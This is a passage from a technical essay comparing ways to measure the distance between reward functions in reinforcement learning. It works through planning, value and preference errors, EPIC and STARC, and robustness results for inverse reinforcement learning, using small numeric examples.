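| Comparing two policies | A number x | Absolute difference between x and J(π₁; R) − J(π₂; R) |
| Learning the reward | A reward R̂ | L2 distance between R̂ and R |

For imitation, someone who knows π₀ exactly can deploy a copy of it, and the loss is then zero whatever the target is, so the reward doesn't matter. This loss also counts doing better than π₀ as an error. If π₀ takes the first action 60% of the time and A is the target, always taking the first action has a loss of 0.4.

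In the last row, the application is learning the reward itself. The L2 distance is a poor guide to behaviour, but it is a reasonable loss for someone who wants the reward values themselves.

Lazzati and Metelli also suggest deploying a reward when the exact application will only become known later. Suppose somebody will eventually ask for the return of one trajectory, but nobody knows which. The loss can then be the largest error over all trajectories:

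max |G(ξ; R̂) − G(ξ; R)|.

The three-lane road has about 726 million possible sequences of states and actions, far too many to treat as separate problems. This one loss covers them all and is easy to compute, because one can find the worst state and action at each step separately.

### Valuing and comparing policies

Somebody who uses a reward to judge how good various policies are needs the returns themselves to be accurate. The value error is the largest mistake for any policy:

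Value(R̂; R) = max |J(π; R̂) − J(π; R)|, over all policies π.

For A and B this is 1 in both directions, because always taking the second action returns 0 under A and 1 under B.

If the application is to compare two particular policies, only the difference between their returns matters. Write ΔJ(R) for J(π₁; R) − J(π₂; R). The preference error is

Pref(R̂; R) = |ΔJ(R̂) − ΔJ(R)|.

The first action beats the third by 1 under A and by 0.9 under B, so the error for that comparison is 0.1. The second action ties with the third under A and beats it by 1 under B, so the error is 1. The first action beats the second by 1 under A but loses to it by 0.1 under B, so the error is 1.1.

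The preference error depends on the strength of a preference as well as its direction, so a substitute that favours the better policy can have a larger error than one that favours the worse policy. On the road, Alice's reward gives always going right an expected return 0.39 higher than always going left. A substitute that puts the difference at 1 favours the better policy but has an error of 0.61. A substitute that puts it at −0.01 favours the worse policy and has an error of only 0.4. For somebody who only has to pick one of the two policies, a better loss is the expected return given up by the pick, with X containing only those two policies. This loss is 0 for the first substitute and 0.39 for the second.

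The preference error is symmetric, and a construction in *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) helps explain why. A premetric on the outputs of a function f defines a premetric on its inputs, where the distance between x and y is the distance between f(x) and f(y). Here f maps each reward to the number ΔJ, and the distance between two outputs is their absolute difference. The preference error inherits symmetry and the triangle inequality from that distance. It is zero between two different rewards if they give the same ΔJ.

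The value error works the same way, with a function that maps each reward to a list of every policy's return. The planning error doesn't fit this pattern, because it uses the substitute to choose the policy and the target to score it.

The greedy-policy error is like the planning error, except that it ignores the future. Let a(s) be the action with the highest immediate reward under R̂ in state s. Then

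Greedy(R̂; R) = E[max R(s, a) − R(s, a(s))],

where the maximum is over actions a, and the average is over states s from a fixed distribution. Lazzati and Metelli trace this measure to work inspired by the training of InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI. It suits a chatbot if a state is a prompt, an action is a whole answer, and the answer doesn't affect the next prompt. For a single decision, such as the one between three actions, it equals the planning error when there are no ties.

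In longer tasks the two can differ a lot. In the hall example, an agent could finish at once for 5, or enter the hall for 0 and finish from there for 10. Shaping changed these three rewards to 3, 3.4 and 4. The table shows the error from using either reward function in place of the other, with the discount still at 0.9.

| Application | Shaped reward in place of original | Original reward in place of shaped |
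|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0 | 0 |
| Comparing the two routes | 0 | 0 |
| Valuing a policy | 2 | 2 |
| Taking the greedy action at the start | 5 | 0.4 |

Shaping lowers every return by 2, which makes the returns themselves wrong but doesn't affect planning or the comparison of routes. Shaping also changes the greedy action at the start from finishing to entering the hall. The usual reason for ignoring shaping therefore holds for only some of these applications.

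A substitute reward with a small value error is good enough for planning and for comparing policies in the same environment. If no policy's return is off by more than v, the preference error and the planning error are each at most 2v, by the same argument that gave the bound for plain subtraction. A small planning error does not guarantee a small value error. For example, A and (0.5, 0, 0) have a planning error of zero in both directions but a value error of 0.5. The value error is at most the largest trajectory error, whatever the transition probabilities, because expected returns are averages over trajectories.

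### Changing what the agent can do

In constrained planning, a second function c gives each step a cost, and the agent may only use policies with an expected cost of at most k. Setting c = (1, 0, 0) and k = 0 removes the first action.

An agent that optimises A then has no reason to prefer the second action to the third. Under B these are worth 1 and 0, so the agent can lose up to 1 if B is the target. An agent that optimises B takes the second action and loses nothing if A is the target, because both remaining actions are worth 0 under A. The errors have therefore changed from 0.1 and 1, with all three actions available, to 1 and 0, although neither reward function has changed.

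Values of k between 0 and 1 limit how often the agent may take the first action. An agent that optimises A takes that action as often as allowed and, in the worst case, takes the third action the rest of the time.

| Largest allowed share of the first action (k) | A in place of B | B in place of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.325 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The errors are 1 − 0.9k and k, so A is the safer substitute only when k is above about 0.53.

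New dynamics can have the same effect. Suppose the three actions are doors to three rooms, and the reward depends on which room the agent enters. In the new environment, the first door leads to the first room with probability q and otherwise to the third. An agent that optimises A still takes the first door, and loses 1 − 0.9q if B is the target. An agent that optimises B takes the second door, and loses q if A is the target. With q = 0.2, the errors are 0.82 and 0.2.

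An application-aware distance is therefore only as reliable as the description of the application. An error measured as 0.1 with all three actions available could be larger once an action or a door stops working.

### Losing symmetry

Using an asymmetric error requires knowing which reward is the target. Two learned rewards with no target have two planning errors, one for each choice of target. Neither is the distance between the rewards, but the larger is a cautious summary.

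Some of the asymmetry can come from scale. One of Lazzati and Metelli's examples for the greedy-policy error has two actions and the rewards (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Using the first reward in place of the second gives an error of 0.5, and the reverse gives an error of 1. Dividing each error by the target's range would make both 1. This doesn't remove the asymmetry between A and B, because both have a range of 1. Their errors differ because A's best action is nearly the best under B, while B's best action is the worst under A.

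Someone who can't tell whether the target is A or B loses at most 0.1 by optimising A but could lose 1 by optimising B, a difference that no symmetric distance between A and B can show.

Whether the planning error is zero can depend on which reward is the target and which is the substitute. If the target is (0, 0, 0), an agent that optimises A loses nothing, but if the target is A, an agent that optimises (0, 0, 0) may lose 1. A planning error of zero therefore means only that the substitute can safely replace the target. Nyanhongo and colleagues favour pseudometrics because a pseudometric distance of zero identifies equivalent rewards.

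### Losing the triangle inequality

Add a third reward, C = (0, 1, 0). Using A in place of B costs 0.1. Using B in place of C costs nothing, because the second action is best under both. But using A in place of C costs 1, because the first action is worthless under C. The triangle inequality would require

Plan(A; C) ≤ Plan(A; B) + Plan(B; C),

and here 1 exceeds 0.1 + 0. The error of 0.1 depends on B's high value for the first action. The error of 0 depends only on B's best action, so it allows C to give the first action any value below 1.

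Learned rewards therefore can't be reliably judged by comparing them with a stand-in for the target. If C is the target and B the stand-in, B appears perfect when measured against C, and A appears almost perfect when measured against B, but an agent that optimises A loses all the reward available under C.

Taking the larger of the two planning errors for each pair of rewards would make the measure symmetric, but it could still violate the triangle inequality. The rewards (1, 0.99, 0), (0.99, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) from the earlier example are a counterexample. The larger error is 0.01 between the first and second and 0 between the second and third, but 1 between the first and third.

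A stand-in S still works if we compare it with the target by the value error instead:

Plan(R̂; R) ≤ Plan(R̂; S) + 2 × Value(S; R).

If S gives every policy's return to within 0.01 of the target's, the loss measured with S understates the loss under the target by at most 0.02. B's returns differ from C's by up to 0.9, so the bound for A is 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 1.9, which is correct but too large to be useful. A good stand-in therefore needs returns close to the target's, even if it already has the same best policy.

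### Ties among optimal policies

The planning error counts the worst of the substitute's optimal policies because nothing in the substitute favours one over another. With (0, 0, 0) as the substitute and A as the target, the error is 1, although an agent that breaks ties at random would lose only 0.67 on average. Lazzati and Metelli describe an environment with H steps where one policy earns the maximum reward of 1 on every step and another earns nothing. A substitute that makes all policies optimal there has a planning error of H, the largest possible.

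Under this rule, a small change in the substitute can cause a large change in the planning error. With A as the target, the substitute (0.001, 0, 0) has an error of 0, while (0, 0, 0) has an error of 1. But if the substitute stays the same and the target's returns change by at most v, the error changes by at most 2v.

Exact ties are probably rare in rewards from a neural network, but incomplete training has a similar effect. Suppose training on A stops once the agent's return is within 0.1 of the best. The agent then takes the first action at least 90% of the time, but it could take the third action the rest of the time. If B is the target, the agent's return could be as low as 0.81, a loss of 0.19 instead of 0.1. The planning error leaves this out because it assumes optimal policies can be computed exactly. The loss L(R, π) can score the policy that training actually produced.

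### The cost of solving for policies

These errors take little computation in a small environment. Backward induction finds the best action in every state by working from the last step to the first. Computing the planning error takes three of these backward passes: one to find the best return under the target, one to find the substitute's optimal actions, and one to find the worst target return that an agent can get using only those actions. On the three-lane road, each pass takes about 2,000 multiplications.

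Computing the value error takes two optimisation passes. The difference between a policy's returns under the two rewards is its return under R̂ − R, so one pass finds the largest difference and the other finds the smallest. The preference error can be estimated by running both policies many times and averaging each one's returns, which requires no optimisation.

Computing the planning error in a large environment requires training policies, which is unnecessary for the EPIC distance. This difference matters even more when a distance is used to learn a reward. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) minimises the EPIC distance during training. Minimising the planning error instead would require solving a new planning problem at every update. The result would usually not help in choosing the next update, because a small change to the substitute reward leaves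 the planning error unchanged unless it changes which policies are optimal for that reward.

### From the best action to the whole reward

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), the choice of measure determines whether any method can succeed. A predictor watches a person who is still learning what they like, such as a user trying out films. After each choice, the predictor estimates the person's reward, and its errors are summed over T estimates. The paper considers a scale of measures, which work as follows when there is a single state.

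- The best-response distance is the target reward lost by taking the estimate's best action. For one estimate, this is the planning error, apart from the treatment of ties.
- The next measure compares Boltzmann policies, which take action a with probability proportional to e^(βR(a)). If the estimate gives probabilities q and the target gives p, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of q(a) ln(q(a)/p(a)) over all actions. It is large when the estimate makes an action likely that is very unlikely under the target.
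- The norms measure the difference between the rewards themselves, either with L2 or by the largest difference for any action.

The table applies them to A and B.

| Measure | A in place of B | B in place of A |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response distance | 0.1 | 1 |
| KL divergence with β = 10, divided by 10 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| KL divergence with β = 1 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| L2 distance | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| Largest difference | 1 | 1 |

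As β grows, the divergence divided by β approaches the planning error, provided there are no ties. When β is small, the divergence itself is approximately β²/2 times the mean squared difference between the rewards, after subtracting each reward's average, so it is nearly symmetric and depends on every action's reward.

One of the two kinds of learner the paper considers is a no-regret learner, whose average loss per step goes to zero. For the best-response distance, a trivial method works. It predicts a reward of 1 for the action the learner has just taken and 0 for all others. An agent that optimises this estimate copies the learner one step late, so the total error is at most the learner's own total regret plus 1. With several states, the bound adds the number of states instead of 1.

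For the divergence and the norms, no method can guarantee that the average error goes to zero. Suppose the learner always takes the first of three actions, which is optimal for both the reward (1, 0, 0) and the reward (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The learner behaves the same under both rewards, and they are 0.82 apart in L2 distance, so any predictor's total error is at least 0.41T for one of them.

A Boltzmann learner's actions reveal more, because how often it takes each action depends on that action's estimated reward, and the learner's estimates converge to the true reward. The predictor chooses the reward whose Boltzmann policy matches the frequencies seen so far. The paper fixes the sum of the rewards, since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the frequencies. If the learner's total error grows like √T, the predictor's total error, measured by the largest difference, grows only slightly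 faster, so the predictor's average error goes to zero.

That guarantee applies only after the learner has tried every action, and the bound grows in inverse proportion to the frequency of the rarest action. With β = 10 and A as the reward, the learner eventually takes the second action about once in 22,000 choices. The bound is then about 44,000/β, or 4,400, times the error in the frequencies.

For this learner, the paper offers only conjectures about the divergence and the best-response distance. With a single state, though, the result for the largest difference already implies a bound on both. The planning error is at most twice the largest difference, and the divergence is at most 2β times that difference. The sharper bound in the conjecture remains open. It grows like β√(nT) for n actions and doesn't depend on how rare the rarest action is.

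A small divergence also limits the best-response distance, but less tightly than the paper states. Its proposition gives both totals the same growth rate, but its proof gives a bound that shrinks only with the square root of the divergence. A two-action example shows that the square root is necessary. With β = 1, a target of (0.1, 0) and an estimate of (0, 0.1), the divergence is 0.005 and the loss is 0.1. Replacing 0.1 with 0.01 in both divides the divergence by 100 but the loss by only 10.

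According to the paper's conclusion, the best-response distance may not be very useful in practice, because it guarantees only the best action, while one may want a reward that still leads to good behaviour in a different environment. For example, the trivial method predicts (1, 0, 0) whether the second action is worth 0.9 or 0, so its prediction doesn't help in choosing another action if the first becomes unavailable.

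A norm would detect that error, but it also penalises errors that don't matter in the new environment. The planning error without the first action is closer to what is needed, because it depends only on the choice between the other two. But no method can guarantee a small error for a learner that only takes the first action, because that behaviour gives no information about which of the other two is better.

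## Where the two kinds of distance disagree

People want a distance between reward functions to predict how much harm it will do to substitute one for another. The argument for application-aware distances is that the same substitute does different amounts of harm in different uses, so no single number can predict the harm for all of them.

The premise about what people want is true of anyone choosing a reward to train an agent on, but people also compare rewards for other reasons. Nyanhongo and colleagues used distances to work out which agent a reward came from. Skalse and Abate mention research that infers rewards to understand animal behaviour, where the reward is the finding and nobody optimises it. Lazzati and Metelli would count this as a use, since their list of applications includes learning the reward for its own sake. But if every purpose counts as a use, every distance measures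 the error in some use, and the dispute is only about which uses matter.

The harm done by using the wrong reward depends on what it is used for. Lazzati and Metelli imagine a driver who goes very fast, either because they enjoy it or because they are late. A reward for speed and a reward for punctuality both predict fast driving when the driver is late, but they predict different behaviour when the driver has plenty of time. Using the wrong one doesn't affect the first prediction but may cause a large error in the second.

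Whether the conclusion follows depends on what "predict" means. If it means giving the exact loss, the conclusion follows immediately, because one number can't be both zero and large. A single number can't even rank substitutes correctly for every use. Suppose the target is (1, 0.5, 0) and the two substitutes are (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0). When all three actions are available, the first substitute loses nothing and the second loses 0.5. When the first action is unavailable, the first substitute loses 0.5 and the second loses nothing. Any single number that puts one substitute closer to the target therefore ranks them wrongly for one of these uses. EPIC and the minimal version of STARC both give a distance of 0.5 for the first substitute and 0.71 for the second, which is the right order only when the first action is available.

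Lazzati and Metelli similarly conclude that someone with two applications should in general learn two rewards from the same feedback, because the reward chosen for each application has the smallest possible worst-case error in that application.

A single distance can still give an upper bound on the harm in many uses at once. If two rewards never differ by more than δ on any step of an H-step run, the planning error is at most 2Hδ, whatever the transition probabilities are. The argument therefore rules out a distance that is accurate for every use, but not one that gives a guarantee for every use. The guarantee is often too loose to help. For example, plain subtraction puts (1, 0, 0) and (100, 0, 0) 99 apart, although they differ only in scale. A distance that ignores changes such as scaling can give a tighter guarantee, but only for uses in which those changes are harmless.

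### The same best action

The rewards (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5) both rank the first action highest, so the planning error, which is the loss from fully optimising the wrong reward, is zero whichever of the two is the true reward. Subtracting the mean from each leaves (0.5, 0, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5, 0), which have a correlation of 0.5, so their Pearson distance is √(0.5/2) = 0.5. With one state and equally likely actions, EPIC, DARD and the minimal version of STARC all give this distance. Under all three, the distance between A = (1, 0, 0) and B = (0.9, 1, 0) is only slightly larger, at 0.54, although an agent that optimises B chooses the second action and receives 0 under A instead of the possible 1.

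For an agent that finds the best action and always takes it, the planning error is the better measure. The distance of 0.5 reflects what could happen with an agent that does not. Suppose the target is (1, 0.5, 0) and an agent switches from tossing a coin between the first two actions to always taking the third. Its return under the substitute stays at 0.5, but its target return falls from 0.75 to 0. A fully trained agent would never settle on the third action, because the first is best under both rewards, but a poor training algorithm might produce an agent that does, at least for a while.

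### The same ranking of policies

EPIC, DARD and STARC all remove scale, so they put R and 10R at distance zero. That is right for planning, but every return under 10R is ten times as large as under R. If R is A, the best policy returns 1 under A and 10 under 10A, so the value error, the largest mistake about any policy's return, is 9.

Scale also matters when a designer adds another reward, such as (0, 5, 0) for a second goal. Adding this to A gives (1, 5, 0), so the agent takes the second action, while adding it to 10A gives (10, 5, 0), so the agent takes the first. Scale also affects predictions of a person's behaviour. A person who makes mistakes in the Boltzmann pattern, with β = 1, takes the first action 58% of the time if their reward is A and 99.99% of the time if it is 10A.

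The units of reward are arbitrary, so a tenfold difference is arguably not an error until somebody fixes the units. This argument is strong when the data contain no information about scale, because then no method could have learned it, but weaker when the data do determine the scale, as noisy comparisons do under the Bradley–Terry model. In practice, a wrong scale is easy to correct. If two rewards differ only by a constant factor, knowing the true return of one policy is enough to find that factor, as long as the return isn't zero.

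### The same average reward

Suppose action a leads to outcome x or outcome y with equal chance, and action b always gives a reward of 0.2. One reward function gives 1 at x and −1 at y, and the other reverses these values. Under both, action a has an expected reward of 0, so b is the better choice. The two reward functions differ only by S′-redistribution, and their STARC distance is 0.

Now suppose a always leads to x. Then a is worth 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. An agent that optimises the second reward takes b and gets 0.2, so it loses 0.8 if the first is the target. An agent that optimises the first reward takes a, and loses 1.2 if the second is the target.

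This case is often less of a problem for STARC than it looks. In the new environment the two rewards rank the actions in opposite orders, so the STARC distance there is 1, the maximum. Computing the distance in that environment, as Skalse and colleagues recommend, would reveal the problem. Like the STARC distance, the planning error is zero in the old environment, so it also needs to be computed in the new one. EPIC and DARD give a distance of 0.99 even in the old environment, using transitions from a random policy and setting γ = 0 because there is only one decision. EPIC's sensitivity to outcomes that average out, which was a fault in the earlier example of a coin and two buttons, gives a useful warning here.

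The size of the change matters too. If a leads to x with probability q, it is worth 2q − 1 under the first reward and 1 − 2q under the second. Action b stays best under both until q passes 0.6, so a small change from 0.5 causes no planning error. At q = 0.61, the planning errors are 0.02 and 0.42, while the STARC distance has jumped from 0 to 1. Both results are correct. Under the first reward the two actions are now worth 0.22 and 0.2, so a loss of 0.02 is small in absolute terms but is all that the choice of action could gain.

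The table puts the three pairs together, with A and 10A as the second pair.

| Pair of rewards | L2 | EPIC and DARD | STARC | Error in one use | Error in another use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same best action | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Planning: 0 | Planning without the first action: 0.5 |
| Same ranking of policies | 9 | 0 | 0 | Planning: 0 | Valuing a policy: 9 |
| Same average reward | 2.83 | 0.99 | 0 | Planning with equal chances: 0 | Planning when a always leads to x: 0.8 or 1.2 |

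### Reasons to prefer a general-purpose distance

The best reason to prefer a general-purpose distance is that the reward's use may be unknown or may change. In all three pairs, checking only the planning error in the current environment would reveal nothing wrong. Suppose a developer has two learned rewards, (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5), and the target is (1, 0.5, 0). The planning error would be zero for both, but the STARC distances, 0 and 0.5, would show that only the first is right about how the other two actions compare. This error doesn't matter if the agent will always have all three actions and always take the best one, but it does matter if an action may fail or somebody else may reuse the reward.

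Lazzati and Metelli's answer is to take the largest loss over a whole family of uses when one knows only that the use will come from that family. If any of the three actions might become unavailable, the largest planning error for (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5) is 0.5 in both directions, which exposes the fault. But for A and B it is 1 in both directions, which hides the fact that A was a much safer choice than B when all three actions were available, with errors of 0.1 and 1. An application-aware loss for a wide enough family starts to resemble a general-purpose distance and has the same disadvantage. With either approach, how wide to make the family depends on the user's judgement about what might change.

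Pseudometrics are also easier to use in proofs. Skalse and Abate use one to determine which errors in a model of human behaviour are tolerable. Suppose a person with reward R behaves exactly as the model predicts for a slightly different reward R′. The learner then recovers R′, or a reward at distance zero from it. If R′ is within ε of R, the learned reward is also within ε of R, by the triangle inequality. The proof works for any pseudometric that assigns distance zero to rewards for which the model predicts the same behaviour.

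This step fails for the planning error, as the earlier example of A, B and C = (0, 1, 0) showed. A similar theorem about planning would need a different proof, or would have to bound the value error instead.

General-purpose distances have a smaller advantage in computation. Unlike the planning error, EPIC and STARC can be computed without finding optimal policies, but some other application errors take just as little computation.

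### The use that STARC assumes

In the January 2025 version of their paper, Lazzati and Metelli write that Skalse and colleagues measure the distance between rewards "independently of the application". This is correct in the sense that computing a STARC distance doesn't require naming an application. But the theorems about STARC concern a particular kind of loss, the worst-case regret from replacing a policy with one that the substitute reward ranks at least as high.

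That loss fits Lazzati and Metelli's definition of an application error because it is never negative and is zero when the substitute is the target. The application is to accept, in a given environment, any change of policy that doesn't lower the substitute's return. STARC therefore does assume a use, but a very broad one that covers any training algorithm, starting policy and stopping point.

The upper bound even covers constrained planning, where the agent may use only policies with a low enough cost. The substitute ranks its own best allowed policy at least as high as the target's best allowed policy, so the bound covers this pair whatever the costs are. This is why the distance between (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5) can't be zero. A cost on the first action is enough to make the two rewards lead to different choices.

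The guarantee covers only uses that need a ranking of policies in one environment. It doesn't limit the error in a predicted return, since R and 10R rank policies identically but returns under 10R are ten times as large. It also doesn't limit the loss after the transition probabilities change.

The uniqueness theorem states that any two pseudometrics that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors. Soundness and completeness are both defined in terms of worst-case regret over all pairs of policies, so the theorem shows that STARC is the only possible pseudometric, up to constants, for that use. It doesn't show that this is the regret people should care about. Skalse and colleagues therefore go further than the theorem supports when they conclude that they have given "essentially a complete answer" to how one should measure the distance between rewards. They acknowledge in their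 discussion that worst-case regret is "a fairly strong definition of regret" and that a weaker one might allow more permissive metrics.

Full optimisation is an obvious weaker definition, and for that use there is no such pseudometric at all. Take Lazzati and Metelli's pair (1, 0, 0) and (1 − Δ, 1, 0), with Δ greater than zero. Both have a range of 1. Using the first in place of the second has a planning error of Δ, and the reverse has an error of 1. Suppose some symmetric distance d satisfied

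L × d ≤ planning error ≤ U × d

for every pair of rewards with a range of 1. The error of Δ would require L × d ≤ Δ, and the error of 1 would require U × d ≥ 1. So U/L would have to be at least 1/Δ. Since Δ can be as small as we like, no fixed constants work. The problem isn't with ties, because each reward here has a single best action. Symmetry alone makes it impossible.

A small STARC distance still limits the planning error, because STARC's upper bound covers pairs of optimal policies. The lower bound fails, so the planning error may be small even when the STARC distance is large.

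### Wrong assumptions about the person

False alarms matter when researchers use STARC to decide whether a learning method can work. Skalse and Abate do this for inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner needs a behavioural model, a function from a person's reward to the policy they would follow. A model is ε-robust to an error only if the learned reward is always within ε of the target despite that error.

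An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), examined how wrong a model can be before the learner's inferences fail. It treated two rewards as either equivalent or not. The 2024 paper instead measures the distance between them with the minimal version of STARC, and most of the negative results still hold.

If the learner assumes the wrong β for a Boltzmann-rational person, the STARC distance between the learned reward and the target is always zero. For example, if the true β is 10 and the learner assumes 1, the learned reward is ten times the target, apart from shaping and S′-redistribution. That is fine for planning, but it makes every policy's advantage over another look ten times as large. A method that is perfectly robust by the STARC measure can therefore be badly wrong about how much a person prefers one policy to another.

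Errors in the discount or the transition probabilities are much worse. Skalse and Abate prove two results:

- If the learner assumes the wrong discount, no model that potential shaping leaves unchanged is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. The only condition on the environment is that the choice of action makes a difference somewhere.
- If the learner assumes the wrong transition probabilities, the same is true of any model that S′-redistribution leaves unchanged.

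Optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy behaviour all meet both conditions. A mistake of any size is enough, such as a discount of 0.899 instead of 0.9, or a wrong probability for a single action in a single state. Measuring the distance with the true discount or the true probabilities does not help. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary a lot, so such mistakes are practically certain.

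Skalse and Abate illustrate the second result with a grid whose edges wrap around. In the slippery version, an agent that tries to go right moves right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. In one pair of rewards that fits their description, the first reward gives 1 for any rightward move, straight or diagonal, and the second gives −1 for a straight move right and 2 for a diagonal one. Leftward moves get the same numbers with the opposite sign. On the slippery grid, trying to go right is worth 1 on average under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. If the grid isn't slippery, going right is worth 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. Someone who watches a person on the slippery grid can't tell which of the two rewards the person has, and an agent that later optimises the wrong one on the non-slippery grid goes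 in the opposite direction to the one the person wants.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can also lead to very large errors in the inferred reward by this measure. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes the first action 33.6% of the time if the reward is (0.01, 0, 0) and 33.1% of the time if it is (−0.01, 0, 0), yet these rewards are at the maximum STARC distance from each other. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model is robust to such small disturbances for any ε below 1. Ruling out small rewards doesn't help, because (1.01, 1, 1) and (0.99, 1, 1) have the same problem.

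In this last case STARC and the planning error disagree sharply. Optimising the wrong one of these rewards loses 0.01, which is so small that the person's own choices barely reflect it. This loss is 100% of the target's range only because the person is almost indifferent. For most purposes, I would not count this mistake as a serious failure.

### What an error of 0.5 means in practice

An agent can lose nothing by planning with a learned reward whose STARC distance from the true reward is 0.5. For example, (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5) are exactly that far apart and have a planning error of zero. Skalse and Abate call a distance of 0.5 very large and describe such rewards as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°, and orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart.

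However, the rewards behind the theorems are worse than one would expect from that number. The typical argument starts with two possible targets that lead to the same behaviour but are almost 1 apart. The learner sees the same data in both cases, so it gives the same answer, which by the triangle inequality must be at least about 0.5 from one of the targets.

A similar argument applies to planning and does not use the triangle inequality. If two targets rank all policies in opposite orders, then a policy that loses 30% of the range under one loses 70% under the other. The two losses always add up to 100%, so any policy the learner deploys loses at least half the range under one of the targets. The theorems therefore describe a real risk for planning if both targets are realistic possibilities.

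In the hall example, with a discount of 0.9, going through the hall is worth 9, which is 4 more than finishing at once. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person has this reward, and the learner assumes a discount of 0.89. One reward that fits the person's behaviour gives 899 for entering the hall, −1000 for finishing from it and 5 for finishing at once. At the assumed discount, this reward makes the hall worth 899 − 890 = 9, which is again 4 more than finishing at once. At the true discount, it makes the hall worth 899 − 900 = −1, so an agent that optimises it finishes at once and loses 4 under the person's reward, the most it could lose.

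That failure requires enormous rewards that nearly cancel. If the learner considers only rewards between −10 and 10, the advantage of the hall at the true discount is always between 3.9 and 4.1, and the agent makes the right choice. Limiting the size of rewards also helps when the transition probabilities are wrong. In the example with outcomes x and y, rewards of 1 and −1 cause no trouble until the probability of x passes 60%, but rewards of 100 and −100 cause trouble once it passes 50.1%.

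Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their definition considers the worst case, so one bad pair of rewards is enough for a model to fail. They suggest that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of the negative results, as long as the set contains the target. If the target has a 95% chance of being in the set, and the learner always picks a reward from the set when it can, then any guarantee for that set holds with at least 95% probability. Some evidence suggests that typical errors are milder than the worst case. In their longer paper, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the learned reward, but more accurate models reduced them.

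Whether the learned reward leads to bad behaviour depends on how it is used. If the designer trains the agent with the same wrong discount of 0.89 that the learner assumed, the hall is worth 899 − 890 = 9 and finishing at once is worth 5, so the agent goes through the hall, as the person usually does. The two mistakes cancel because the learner chose the reward to explain the person's behaviour at that discount. Someone who only wants to copy the person's best actions in the same environment therefore loses nothing, even though the learned reward is as far from the target as possible at the true discount.

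Errors from wrong transition probabilities cancel in the same way if the agent plans inside the learner's faulty simulator, but not if it trains in the real environment. No errors cancel when the reward is used to find out what the person values, which is the use Skalse and Abate have in mind.

Lazzati and Metelli hold that a wrong assumption about the person is tolerable whenever the result in the application is acceptable. This is sensible but hard to act on. Assuming that a driver is optimal, instead of merely close to optimal, leaves fewer candidate rewards and allows a guarantee of smaller error, but the guarantee holds only if the assumption is true. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that the error from a false assumption is unknown. Measuring it would require the target reward or a test of the result itself.

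## Choosing what to deploy when the target reward is uncertain

Computing an application error requires the target reward, which is usually unknown when the reward is learned. But feedback rules out many rewards, and we can compute how much a given choice would lose under each one that remains. Lazzati and Metelli propose deploying the choice whose largest loss across these remaining rewards is smallest. Their method requires a loss for the application, but no general-purpose distance between rewards.

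### Turning feedback into candidate rewards

The feasible set contains every reward R that is consistent with the feedback. Each kind of feedback sets its own condition on R.

| Feedback | Condition on R |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator's policy π is optimal | J(π; R) = J*(R) |
| The demonstrator's policy π is within t of optimal | J(π; R) ≥ J*(R) − t |
| An error-free person likes trajectory ξ₂ at least as much as ξ₁ | G(ξ₁; R) ≤ G(ξ₂; R) |
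| A person who errs as Bradley–Terry assumes picks ξ₁ with probability q | G(ξ₁; R) − G(ξ₂; R) = ln(q/(1 − q)) |
| An error-free person likes policy π₂ at least as much as π₁ | J(π₁; R) ≤ J(π₂; R) |

The last kind is new in Lazzati and Metelli's work. Their example is showing someone videos of two other people driving and asking who drives better. Almost any other statement about the target reward can serve as feedback, for example that one step is worth 80% of the return of some trajectory. A reward has to meet the conditions set by every piece of feedback, so adding feedback can shrink the set of compatible rewards but never enlarge it.

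Suppose a demonstrator chooses among three actions and always takes the first. If we assume that the demonstrator is optimal, the reward function A = (1, 0, 0) is feasible and the reward function B = (0.9, 1, 0) is not. If we assume only that the demonstrator is within 0.1 of optimal, both are feasible.

### Minimising the largest loss

Most reward-learning algorithms pick one reward from the feasible set by a rule of thumb, or take whichever one the optimiser reaches. They don't estimate how bad the result may be if the target is a different reward in the set.

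The worst-case error of deploying x is the largest loss L(R, x) for any R in the feasible set. The minimax choice is the x with the smallest worst-case error, and Lazzati and Metelli call that smallest error the uninformativeness of the feedback for the application:

I = min over x of [max over feasible R of L(R, x)].

An uninformativeness of zero means that some choice is safe whichever candidate is the target. A developer can calculate I without knowing the target, and so can compare I with the largest acceptable loss before deploying anything.

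In Lazzati and Metelli's example, the fast driver is late and does 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 50. For a day when the driver isn't late, the reward for speed predicts 100 and the reward for punctuality predicts 50, so using either one risks an error of 50 km/h. A prediction of 75 is off by 25 whichever reward is correct, so 75 is the minimax choice and the uninformativeness is 25.

A prediction of 75 is certain to be wrong, because neither candidate predicts it, but it may still be the best one to give. If the candidates are equally likely, every prediction from 50 to 100 has the same average error of 25, and only 75 rules out an error larger than that. Someone who only wants to know whether the driver will break the limit needs a prediction chosen with a different loss, because 75 is a poor answer to that question and implies yes just as 100 does.

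Lazzati and Metelli point out that some older imitation algorithms make a minimax choice. These algorithms search for a policy that does nearly as well as the demonstrator under every reward in some class, such as all weighted sums of a few chosen features. A policy that matches the demonstrator's average features has the same return as the demonstrator under every such reward, so the algorithm does not need to identify the target.

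### The centre of the feasible set

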